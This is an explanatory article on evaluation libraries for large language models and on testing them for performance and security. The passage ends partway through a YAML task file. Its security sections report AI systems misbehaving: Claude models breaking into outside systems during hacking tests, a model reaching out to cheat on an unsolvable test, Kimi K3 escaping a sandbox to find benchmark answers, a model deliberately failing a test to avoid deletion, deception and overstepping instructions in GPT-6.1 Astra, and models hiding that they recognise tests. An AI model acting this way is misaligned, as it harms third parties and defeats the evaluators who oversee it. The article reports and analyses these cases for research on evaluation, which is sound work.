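# Evaluating large language models for performance and security, and how shared libraries standardise the results

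## What an evaluation library does

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. To evaluate one, a tester gives it inputs and applies a grading rule to its replies. An evaluation library, often called a harness, is software that loads the questions, sends them to the model, grades the replies and stores the results. Well-known examples are the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM, PromptBench and Inspect. These libraries exist because small differences in how people run a test can change a model's score a lot, and a score that depends on who ran the test is a poor guide to which model to use or whether one is safe to release.

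### From prompt to text

A model computes with numbers, so software first splits the input text (the prompt) into pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. A token can be a single character, a whole word or something in between. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook from a team at the AI company Hugging Face, gives the example of *dis*, *similar*, *ity* and *ly*, which combine into several related words. Most developers now choose the tokens with byte pair encoding, a statistical method that selects sub-words by how often they occur in a reference text. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary.

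The model takes a sequence of tokens and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks a token (the most probable one, or one drawn with some randomness), adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The loop stops at a length limit or when the model produces a token that marks the end.

The same probabilities have a second use. An evaluator can take a finished answer and ask how likely the model was to produce it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write out the calculation. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₀, y₁ and so on, it is

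log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + log p(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) + …

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1. One pass through the model is enough to score an answer, because the model makes a prediction at every position in the input at once. An evaluator can choose between generation scoring, which grades the text that the model writes, and log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers without having the model write anything. Log-likelihood scoring is not always possible, because most companies that sell access to their models over the internet do not return the probabilities.

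### Items, metrics, judges and scaffolds

An item is one question or task in a test, and a benchmark is a set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for years the standard benchmark of general knowledge, has about 16,000 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects, including high-school mathematics and biology. Its metric, the formula that turns graded answers into a number, is accuracy. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a model that gets 14,000 of 16,000 items right scores 87.5%.

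An evaluator can average MMLU results over all the items, as the official script does, or score each of the 57 subjects and average those scores. Biderman and colleagues put the difference at several percentage points and add that evaluators often don't report which average they used. Metrics with the same name can also compute different things. Open Evals found tasks labelled "exact match" whose code compared only the beginning or end of the answer with the reference, or stripped out punctuation first.

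Many evaluations use multiple choice because it limits the possible answers to a short list that a program can check. Free-form answers are harder to grade because people can express one idea in many wordings, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Evaluators can also accept some circularity and use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, often against a written list of criteria. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that judges can handle free-form answers and nuance, but that their grades can vary from run to run and evaluators have to calibrate them against human graders.

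Many current tests ask a model to act as an agent and complete a task over many steps, such as repairing a program or booking a flight, rather than answer a single question. The model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to use them. The grader also has to check the result of the agent's actions. In Anthropic's example, the grader has to look in the reservations database, because an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no booking.

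The scaffold can matter almost as much as the model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding test, Claw-SWE-Bench, whose designers fixed the prompt, the budget, the workspace and the grading. Changing the scaffold then shifted scores by 27.4 points, and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. An agent's score without the name of its scaffold says rather little about the model. (Confusingly, *Doc2Harness* uses "harness" for the scaffold, and Anthropic distinguishes an "agent harness" from an "evaluation harness". Only the latter is an evaluation library.)

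### What to measure and how to measure it

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 open-source evaluation libraries as software. They distinguish the benchmark, which consists of tasks, data, reference answers and metrics, from the library, which calls the model, handles errors, combines results and reports them. People often conflate the two, although either can fail without the other. Fragile software gives unreliable results even when the metric is sound, and reliable software can correctly run a bad test.

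One of their examples of fragility is a function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library for "intersection over union", a measure of how well a predicted region overlaps the true one. The formula left out false positives, so it computed recall, the share of the true region that the prediction covers. The code ran without crashing, and the numbers looked plausible until a user checked them against another implementation. In a more drastic case, the LM Evaluation Harness tested Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA. The model scored 0.615 with one program for running models, vLLM, and 0.070 with another, from Hugging Face, because the two handled tokens and text generation in incompatible ways.

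These individual bug reports don't show how common such errors are. Of the 16,560 user-reported issues that Zhao and colleagues classified, 8.3% came from code that ran but gave wrong results, compared with 24.3% from missing features and 20.3% from poor documentation. The 8.3% may be an undercount, since users can only report errors they notice, and a plausible wrong number is easy to miss.

A benchmark's name does not fully specify how a model is measured. Biderman and colleagues point to an earlier comparison of three implementations of MMLU (the original code, HELM's and the LM Evaluation Harness's). The scores differed widely, and so did the ranking of the models.

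### One item from start to finish

Most libraries process an item in much the same way. The LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* page describes the steps in that library. An invented example of an item is the question "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?", with the choices oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium.

The library first loads the dataset, in which each item is a row with named fields for the question, the choices and the position of the correct choice. It then fills in the prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for these fields. A typical template starts with "Question:" and the question, lists the choices on separate lines labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:" so that the model can supply the answer.

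Next the library queries the model. With log-likelihood scoring, it gets the model's probability for each possible answer and takes the most probable as the model's choice. With generation scoring, it sends the prompt once and gets text back, perhaps "The answer is B, carbon dioxide." It then extracts the answer with a filter, commonly a search pattern that looks for a letter. If the pattern accepts only a bare "B", the library marks the item wrong even though the model answered correctly.

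The scorer compares the extracted letter with the reference and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator ran an item several times, the library combines the results into one, for instance by majority vote. It then averages the scores across all items and reports a standard error, which measures how much the average might vary by chance.

Finally, an evaluation library saves a log. In *AuditKIT* (2026), a newer library, the log holds the model's outputs, the configuration, any errors, the number of items the software could not score, the mean and the standard error. Another group can inspect the saved outputs, or regrade them under a different rule, without paying to run the model again.

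An evaluator specifies most of this in a small file. A tutorial for the LM Evaluation Harness shows a complete file for BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Its nine lines give the location of the data, the template, the permitted answers, a version number and little else. Specifying a test still causes many problems. Zhao and colleagues divide an evaluation into five stages (installing the software, specifying the test, running the model, assessing the outputs and reporting), and 41.4% of the issues they classified fell in the specifying stage, where the library has to connect to outside models, datasets and judges.

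### Before shared code

Early on, each group wrote its own evaluation scripts. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the LM Evaluation Harness and so have a stake in the matter, compare what happens to a benchmark to a game of telephone. Researchers publish a benchmark, usually with code. Other groups rewrite that code to suit their own models, and details get lost. Some benchmarks predate the practice of prompting a model, so they had no original code for it and everybody had to improvise. Papers often described their method by pointing to an earlier paper, which might not have released its code either.

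The details that got lost were small. For example, nearly every question in ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, has four choices, but one has five, and a script that assumes four will mishandle it. Sometimes researchers could not rerun a test at all. When Meta released its first Llama model, its researchers had to copy the scores of two rival models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from those models' technical reports, because nobody outside the companies that built them could run them.

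A shared evaluation library is meant to make results comparable. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs*, a statement by the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness, says that results from one codebase rarely carry over to another. It proposes testing every model on the same inputs with the same code, and giving each task a version number. Evaluators would no longer have to rewrite the same scripts, and could compare new scores with old ones. The Harness leaves the choice of benchmark to its users but provides a default setup for each task. According to Biderman and colleagues, naming the task and the version of the code has become a de facto standard for reporting.

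An evaluation library makes it easy for two groups to run the same test, but it does not require them to. Anyone can change a prompt by editing one line, so sharing a library may not be enough to standardise results. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

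### Reproducible but not comparable

An evaluation library is meant to make results reproducible and scores comparable. A result is reproducible when another group can follow the published description and get the same result within the stated error. Two scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models and not the way people tested them.

Biderman and colleagues ran several open models on the harder part of ARC with two common prompt styles. One shows the model only the question and compares the probabilities of the possible answers. The other lists the choices behind letters, as in the photosynthesis item. Three of the models, all from 2023, scored as follows:

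| Model | Choices not shown | Choices shown with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |

Suppose one laboratory publishes a score of 40.2% for Falcon-7B and another publishes 25.9%, each with its full code. Both results are reproducible, since anyone can rerun either test and should get within about three points of the published figure. But both laboratories tested the same model, so the 14-point gap between their results is not due to the model.

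The problem is worse when comparing models. Falcon's 40.2% and Llama's 42.8% look about equal. When both models see lettered choices, Falcon falls 17 points behind, to roughly what blind guessing earns on four choices. When the choices are hidden from both, their scores are close again. Using one prompt for every model therefore removes one source of confusion, but it doesn't establish which gap is the real one. GPT-NeoX-20B, another model in the experiment, also dropped to chance level with the lettered prompt. After reading its outputs, the researchers attributed the drop to a failure to follow the format. The model could score well above chance on the same questions when the prompt hid the choices.

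*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of ten governmental members, recommends always grading every model the same way, but letting the aim of the evaluation determine how strictly to standardise prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular prompt works better for one model than for another has to use the same prompt for both. An evaluator who wants to know what each model is capable of may have to adapt the prompt, because a prompt that a model handles badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

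## Why claims about performance and security need testing

The argument for testing a language model before relying on it has three premises:

1. Nobody can read a model's abilities off its design.
2. A single trial can mislead, because a model's output varies with the wording of the prompt.
3. Developers can act on weaknesses that they find before release.

If the first two claims are right, a statement such as "this model can't carry out a cyberattack" needs more support than a technical description and a few tries. The third claim is the reason to run the test, but it has the most mixed record.

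### Design is a poor guide to ability

Developers know how large a model is and what they trained it on, but its abilities come from training, and developers don't write them in by hand. Some limits follow from the design. For example, a model that takes in only text can't read an X-ray. It is much harder to predict how well a model will write software or break into other people's software.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After its announcement in July 2026, it scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). But when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability, they ranked it significantly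 below the most recent models with strong hacking skills, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The popular benchmarks were a poor guide to how well K3 could hack, and a description of its design would probably have been no better.

Three months later Moonshot released an upgrade, K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes it as K3 with much more training. Moonshot had also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. From these facts, an outsider could have predicted that the upgrade would be better at hacking, because of the extra training, or worse, because of the missing material. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the score rose from 33.3% to 81%.

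### One answer is weak evidence

Rewording the prompt changed Mistral-7B's average score on the ARC science questions by 22 points. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. A single answer is even less reliable than an average, because the same prompt can produce different answers from one run to the next.

Rare failures are the bigger worry for security. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in a hundred phrasings of a request. A tester who tries one phrasing at random has a 99% chance of missing the problem, and would need about 300 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

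A single trial can show that a model is able to do something, such as write a working attack. It can't establish how often a model does something or that it never does, and most claims about safety are of these two kinds.

### PromptBench's case for a single library

In *PromptBench*, published in December 2023, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), a team led from Microsoft Research Asia, argued on similar grounds for a new evaluation library. They wrote that current models were sensitive to prompts, vulnerable to adversarial prompts (inputs altered on purpose to make a model fail) and exposed to contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in the training data. Existing software addressed only some of these weaknesses. The LM Evaluation Harness, for example, did not support adversarial prompts or dynamic evaluation, which generates fresh test items to avoid contamination.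 The team concluded that there was "an urgent need for a unified library".

The paper supports its claims about the three weaknesses with citations, including one to the team's earlier study of adversarial prompts. Its main text reports no new measurements of them. Each weakness still has a clear consequence for testing. Evaluators should try several wordings if wording matters, include altered prompts if these make a model fail, and write new test items if the model may have seen the existing ones.

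None of that requires a single library, because a group could do all three jobs with three separate programs. Zhu and colleagues argue that we need one library because no existing library does all of this, but that follows only if putting the tests in one codebase makes evaluations better or cheaper. They assert that a unified codebase is indispensable for "easy, fast, and flexible evaluation", but they don't compare evaluations made with and without one. Their case is also mostly about convenience for researchers, who can add their own prompts, models and metrics. They address comparison between groups mainly through three leaderboards, and a library that makes the tests easy for everyone to change may even make that comparison harder.

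Later writers have offered reasons for using common evaluation methods. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that companies could operate across borders more cheaply if the evaluations behind different countries' rules varied little. Taylor (2026), who heads an AI company and earlier established CAISI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and that closing the gap takes public, standardised testing tools. These are sensible arguments for common methods. Shared code is one way to get them, but neither article settles the empirical question of whether it works.

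Zhu and colleagues also wrote that the three weaknesses "pose severe security and privacy issues", but this conflates different problems. Contamination inflates a score without giving an attacker access. Sensitivity to wording causes trouble even when nobody means any harm. Adversarial prompts do involve an attacker, although many of those in PromptBench only use misspellings and swapped words to make a model answer an ordinary question wrongly. A model can therefore fail that test without being useful to a criminal.

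### Two questions about security

A security evaluation tests whether outsiders can make a model misbehave, and whether the model could help people carry out attacks or carry them out itself.

Outsiders attack language models in two main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in the model's input, for instance in a web page that the model will read. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, covers both. It separates tests for such weaknesses from performance tests, which measure accuracy, fluency and reasoning under controlled conditions. A model can do very well on all the performance tests and still be vulnerable to attack.

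UK AISI tests this by having its staff attack models and recording how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round the rules. That time grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The trend is real progress, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed, and several hours may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker.

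The joint test of Kimi K3 instead measured how good the model is at attacking. Evaluators commonly run such tests with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, since a refusal would hide the skill they want to measure. Neither kind of result can replace the other, because a model that refuses every request for attack code may be very good at writing it, and a model that is very bad at hacking may be easy to jailbreak into writing abuse. Strong safeguards may be enough for a skilled model that runs only on the company's own servers, but they offer much less protection once people can download the weights (the files that contain the trained model) and modify them.

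Models sometimes carry out attacks that nobody intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the evaluation partner's misconfigured set-up left it connected to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Taylor lists similar disclosures about systems from OpenAI and Meta. Testing for dangerous abilities is therefore somewhat dangerous, and part of the evaluator's job is to make sure that the test is isolated from real systems.

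### A finding needs a decision

Testing reduces risk when somebody acts on the results by repairing the model, restricting it or holding it back. If a developer finds a weakness and releases the model unchanged, the model is no safer, and the test serves at best as a warning to users.

Liu and colleagues list repairs that a developer can make before release: further training on human feedback, training on examples of attacks, and better training data. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute and companies use its findings to strengthen safeguards. Both sources show that developers can act on findings, but the evidence on how often they do is less encouraging.

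*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, reviewed 449 reports to see how companies and governments responded to them. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk (86%), the review found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Of a larger set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, and only one case involved binding action.

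The 86% figure probably overstates how much companies ignore, because a response counted only if the company published it and tied it to the finding. A problem fixed without an announcement would therefore count as ignored. But customers and regulators, like the researchers, can't tell whether such a problem has been fixed.

OpenAI acted on its own tests in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. These are failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended.

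A test of performance might well have favoured release. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the new model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. Overstepping instructions also does the most damage in such tasks, since nobody is watching each step. The tests reduced risk because OpenAI had a threshold and kept to it. Another laboratory would need both the tests and the threshold to find out whether its own model meets the same standard.

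Moonshot chose to change its model and then release it. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text it trained K3.1 Pro on and from the practice environments it used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It kept general coding skills. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Constantin gives these scores from the company's test:

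| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The comparison version makes this a better experiment than most because it shows what the filtering did. The share of tasks that the model could not solve doubled, from 9.5% without filtering to 19% with it. The filtering also kept the model from passing the rival open model, which fits the stated aim. Without the comparison, a reader would see only that the new model hacks far better than the old one, and might conclude that the filtering had failed.

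No score can establish whether 81% is low enough. The release still gave the public a model that solved more than twice as many of the tasks as Moonshot's previous one. Baptista reports that Moonshot justifies this by arguing that open models also help organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. The company had to decide whether to accept this before it published the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards and the developer loses most of its ability to monitor use or update safeguards.

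Anthropic took a third course with an earlier model, Mythos. *A five-step roadmap* reports that the company discovered the model could find severe flaws in all major web browsers and operating systems. This ability made general release risky, so the company gave several organisations access to the unreleased model to help them secure their systems.

### When the fault lies in the test

A model may fail a task because the tester gave it a bad prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and doing it badly can make a dangerous model look harmless. GPT-NeoX-20B's trouble with lettered choices was a low-stakes example of poor elicitation.

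Sometimes an evaluation is impossible for any model to pass. UK AISI describes a hacking evaluation that a misconfiguration had made unsolvable, so a score of zero would have reflected the error rather than the model's ability. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

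Testers usually treat a failure as a lower bound: the model can do at least what it did in the test, and perhaps more. They can raise that bound by confirming that the task is solvable, trying several prompts and sets of tools, and allowing more time. However, tailoring the set-up to each model makes it harder to test them all alike. A failure after a serious effort is decent evidence that the ability is missing, but not proof, because a later user may find a better prompt. If the model's weights can be downloaded, users can keep looking for one as long as they like.

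### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model more thoroughly may not help if the model holds back. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. A model might also behave well in a test of its conduct because it recognises the test, then behave differently in use.

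Models now commonly recognise when they are being evaluated. According to IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed that it had done so in only 2.3% of interactions, whereas its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a broader trend. The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

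cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic. An investigator looks inside the model with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal state, and a judge scores how far the model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result, in direction or in size. That is the number a reader needs. If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the suspicion does no harm to the evaluation.

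In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. If this holds for current models, alignment tests make them look better aligned than they are. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect as models grow more capable and better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

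The objection weakens bad results much less than good ones, because a tester still learns something when a model misbehaves while suspecting a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a UK AISI hacking test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that convinces itself that its victims are imaginary could do the same outside a test.

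The reply is weaker for good results. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or vary the model's awareness that it is being tested, as in the experiments Hobbhahn describes, and publish how the results change. Until they do, good results from a model that often suspects it is being tested should count for less, though nobody knows how much less.

### Good scores and false assurance

Scores can also be inflated for reasons other than suspicion. *A five-step roadmap*, drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, gives inflated test results and unrealistic test conditions as reasons why evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. An example of the first problem came in August 2026, when Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox (a closed-off environment) to look for a benchmark's answers online. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the same doubt about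 alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game the benchmarks.

Whether a misleading test is worse than none depends on what would have happened without it. If a company would hold a model back unless it passed a test, an uninformative pass does harm by leading the company to release the model. If the company would have released the model anyway, the pass changes little, apart from making users less careful.

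The best protection against unsupported claims is to make narrower ones, which are less useful in advertising but which buyers can check. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment and asking what it measured and what claims that supports. Suppose that a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, all in English and all sent once. The result supports a claim about similar requests sent under those conditions, but not about requests in other languages, users who rephrase and try again, or the model's safety in general.

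### What access gives outside testers

If developers have reasons to present their own models well, an obvious remedy is to let outsiders evaluate them. Key AI companies have committed to this, but access alone does not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that the results are useful.

What testers can find depends on the kind of access they have. Opus 4.6 so rarely disclosed that it recognised a test that a tester who relied on what it wrote would have missed most of those occasions. Anthropic's later measurements needed tools that look inside the model. Outsiders also need specific claims to check. Cotra points out that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine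 human control. Without an agreed method, two auditors with full access may reach different conclusions.

Preparing to give outside evaluators access can lead a company to find incidents it had missed. Anthropic's first search for incidents in its hacking tests covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only after it assembled transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and noticed a set that the search had overlooked. The Belfer Center's researchers would make outside access a formal process, as regulators do for food, drugs and transport, with set procedures for access, for the company's response and repairs, and for checking that the repairs worked.

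## Choosing a library

An evaluator who knows which claim to test can usually use an existing library. Zhao and colleagues found 57 open-source evaluation libraries with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub and some activity in the past year. Their list includes the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM, PromptBench and Inspect.

The Harness is good for running standard benchmarks on many models, HELM for measuring a model in several ways at once, PromptBench for studying the effect of prompts, and Inspect for testing agents. However, Microsoft has archived PromptBench, and HELM's developers stopped adding features in June 2026, which leaves the Harness and Inspect for most new projects.

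### The LM Evaluation Harness

The Harness keeps the description of each test separate from the code that runs the model. The description is a small task file, like the one for BoolQ, written in a simple configuration format called YAML. The maintainers raise a task's version number when a change could alter scores, so readers can tell that results from versions 1 and 2 come from different tests. Evaluators can also share task files, which is easier than explaining a prompt in words.

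A task can make three types of request to a model:

- `loglikelihood` returns the probability of a given answer after a given prompt.
- `loglikelihood_rolling` returns the probability of a whole document, which is a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text.
- `generate_until` returns text that the model writes until it reaches a stopping point.

A back end is the code that connects the Harness to whatever runs the model. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the project's introductory page, lists more than a dozen. Some run the model on the evaluator's own machines, and others call a commercial service. A model run locally can usually handle all three types of request, but the chat services of OpenAI and Anthropic accept only `generate_until`, because they don't return probabilities. Anyone comparing an open model with Claude therefore has to use generation scoring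 for both.

Back ends can also produce different results, as vLLM and Hugging Face's software did in the TriviaQA case. EleutherAI acknowledges that vLLM's output occasionally differs from Hugging Face's, which it treats as the reference, and supplies a script for comparing the two. This convention gives everyone the same number to aim for, though that number may be wrong.

The Harness covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, with hundreds of subtasks and variants. According to EleutherAI, hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, have used it. It is the obvious choice for someone who has trained an open model and wants to compare it with published results. It is less convenient when grading requires running code that a model wrote. For such tasks, the Harness can save the model's outputs without grading them, but the evaluator must then find a safe way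 to run the code and grade the results. As of December 2025, the latest addition in the project's news list was an option, added in July, to remove a model's reasoning before grading its answer.

### HELM

HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), divides an evaluation into a scenario, an adaptation and a set of metrics. The scenario is a use case with data, such as answering the philosophy questions in MMLU. The adaptation is the procedure that gets a general-purpose model to do the task, including the instructions, the number of worked examples and the way the choices appear. Having a separate name for the adaptation helps because most people who quote an MMLU score don't mention it.

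*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measures seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A leaderboard based only on accuracy would rank a slow, toxic model above a faster, less toxic one if it got one more question right. The team first listed the uses and qualities that matter, then chose a subset it could test. Unlike most leaderboards, the paper also states what it leaves out, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English.

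HELM is easy to start. In an example from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, one command runs GPT-2 on ten philosophy questions, a second summarises the results, and a third opens a web page for inspecting them. The first command specifies the subject, the model and the number of questions but leaves the adaptation at its defaults, so users have to check the prompts afterwards to find out what input the model received.

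HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the code as time allows. They will accept widely used models and benchmarks from contributors, but they won't add features to the software or new evaluations to the leaderboards. The core software will probably keep working for a long time, but the scenarios are more likely to break because many depend on outside services that may change. The policy advises users to test scenarios before relying on them.

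HELM remains useful for checking published HELM results, and Stanford CRFM provides instructions for reproducing its leaderboards. But if a company has withdrawn a model from its service, nobody outside the company can rerun the old test on it.

### PromptBench

An evaluation in PromptBench has four steps. The user loads a dataset, loads a model, writes one or more prompts, and defines how to process the inputs and outputs and which metric to apply. Because PromptBench accepts a list of prompts, a researcher can test the same items under several wordings and compare the scores without writing new code.

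Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe several modules that build on this pipeline in the journal version of their paper. One contains prompt-engineering methods, such as telling the model to reason step by step. Others generate adversarial prompts and new test items, and there are also tools for analysing the results. These modules and tools made PromptBench a good fit for research on how prompts affect models. It was less suited to comparing results between groups, because users have to choose how to process the output in the fourth step. For example, one researcher might accept only "positive" as the answer to a question about a review's tone, while another accepts any reply containing the word.

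Zhu and colleagues wrote in the paper that the code "will be continuously supported". In March 2024 they added models that accept images as well as text, and on 26 May they added GPT-4o, which was still the latest item in their list of updates six months later. Microsoft now keeps the repository in an archive of read-only projects "for historical interest or community forking". According to OpenTrain's *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, a page that tracks research code, the last change was on 20 February 2026. Some kind of support therefore lasted a little over two years from the first version of the paper, but most of the visible development was over within six months.

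Anyone can still download the code, and another group could take it over. OpenTrain also found no tagged releases, which are named snapshots of a repository, so anyone repeating a PromptBench study may need the commit identifier, which specifies the exact version of the code the researchers used. For a new study of current models, giving the Harness or Inspect a list of prompts would probably be easier than repairing PromptBench's connections to models.

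### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. A solver is a step that acts on the input. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, while others rewrite the prompt, hold a conversation or run a full agent scaffold.

The introductory example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is the Sally-Anne test, which examines whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. In one item, a sweater is in a bucket, Noah leaves the patio, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to work out where Hannah will look for it (the pantry, since she moved it herself). The evaluation chains three solvers. The first tells the model to reason step by step, the second gets its answer, and the third has the model criticise and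 revise that answer. A judge model then scores the replies, because they are likely to be long. If another group drops the self-criticism step or uses a different judge, it may get a different score even with the same dataset and model.

Inspect's main advantage over the Harness is in testing agents. It can place an agent in a sandbox, limit how long a task runs and apply rules about which actions to allow. It can also give the same task to a person, so that the agent's score can be compared with a human's. A sandbox still needs careful setup, as Claude's break-ins during misconfigured hacking tests showed.

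Inspect logs every evaluation by default, and its viewer lets the evaluator read individual items. Reading them is more important for agents than for multiple choice, since an agent can fail at any of dozens of steps and the final score doesn't show which one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 240 contributors and that a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. The testing organisation METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research switched from its internal software to Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". The institute is promoting its own product, but Apollo's decision is still good evidence that Inspect saves work, because Apollo already had a working alternative and had to put effort into switching. METR's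 and Apollo's results may still not be comparable, since each can write its own tasks and choose its own solvers.

Large evaluations need more than the library. The institute says they also need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track and audit calls to companies' models, and enough computing power to host open models. It published the playbook because most teams build this infrastructure from scratch.

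Inspect also changes quickly. By May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had released version 0.3.226. Frequent updates help the library keep up with changes in the services it uses, but "we used Inspect" could refer to any of many versions.

### One quiz in two libraries

Suppose an evaluator has a file of multiple-choice questions called `quiz.json`. Each row has a `question`, a list of four `choices` and an `answer` such as "B". One row could hold the earlier question about which gas plants absorb. A task file for the Harness might look like this:

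```yaml
task: plant_quiz
dataset_path: json
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    test: quiz.json
test_split: test
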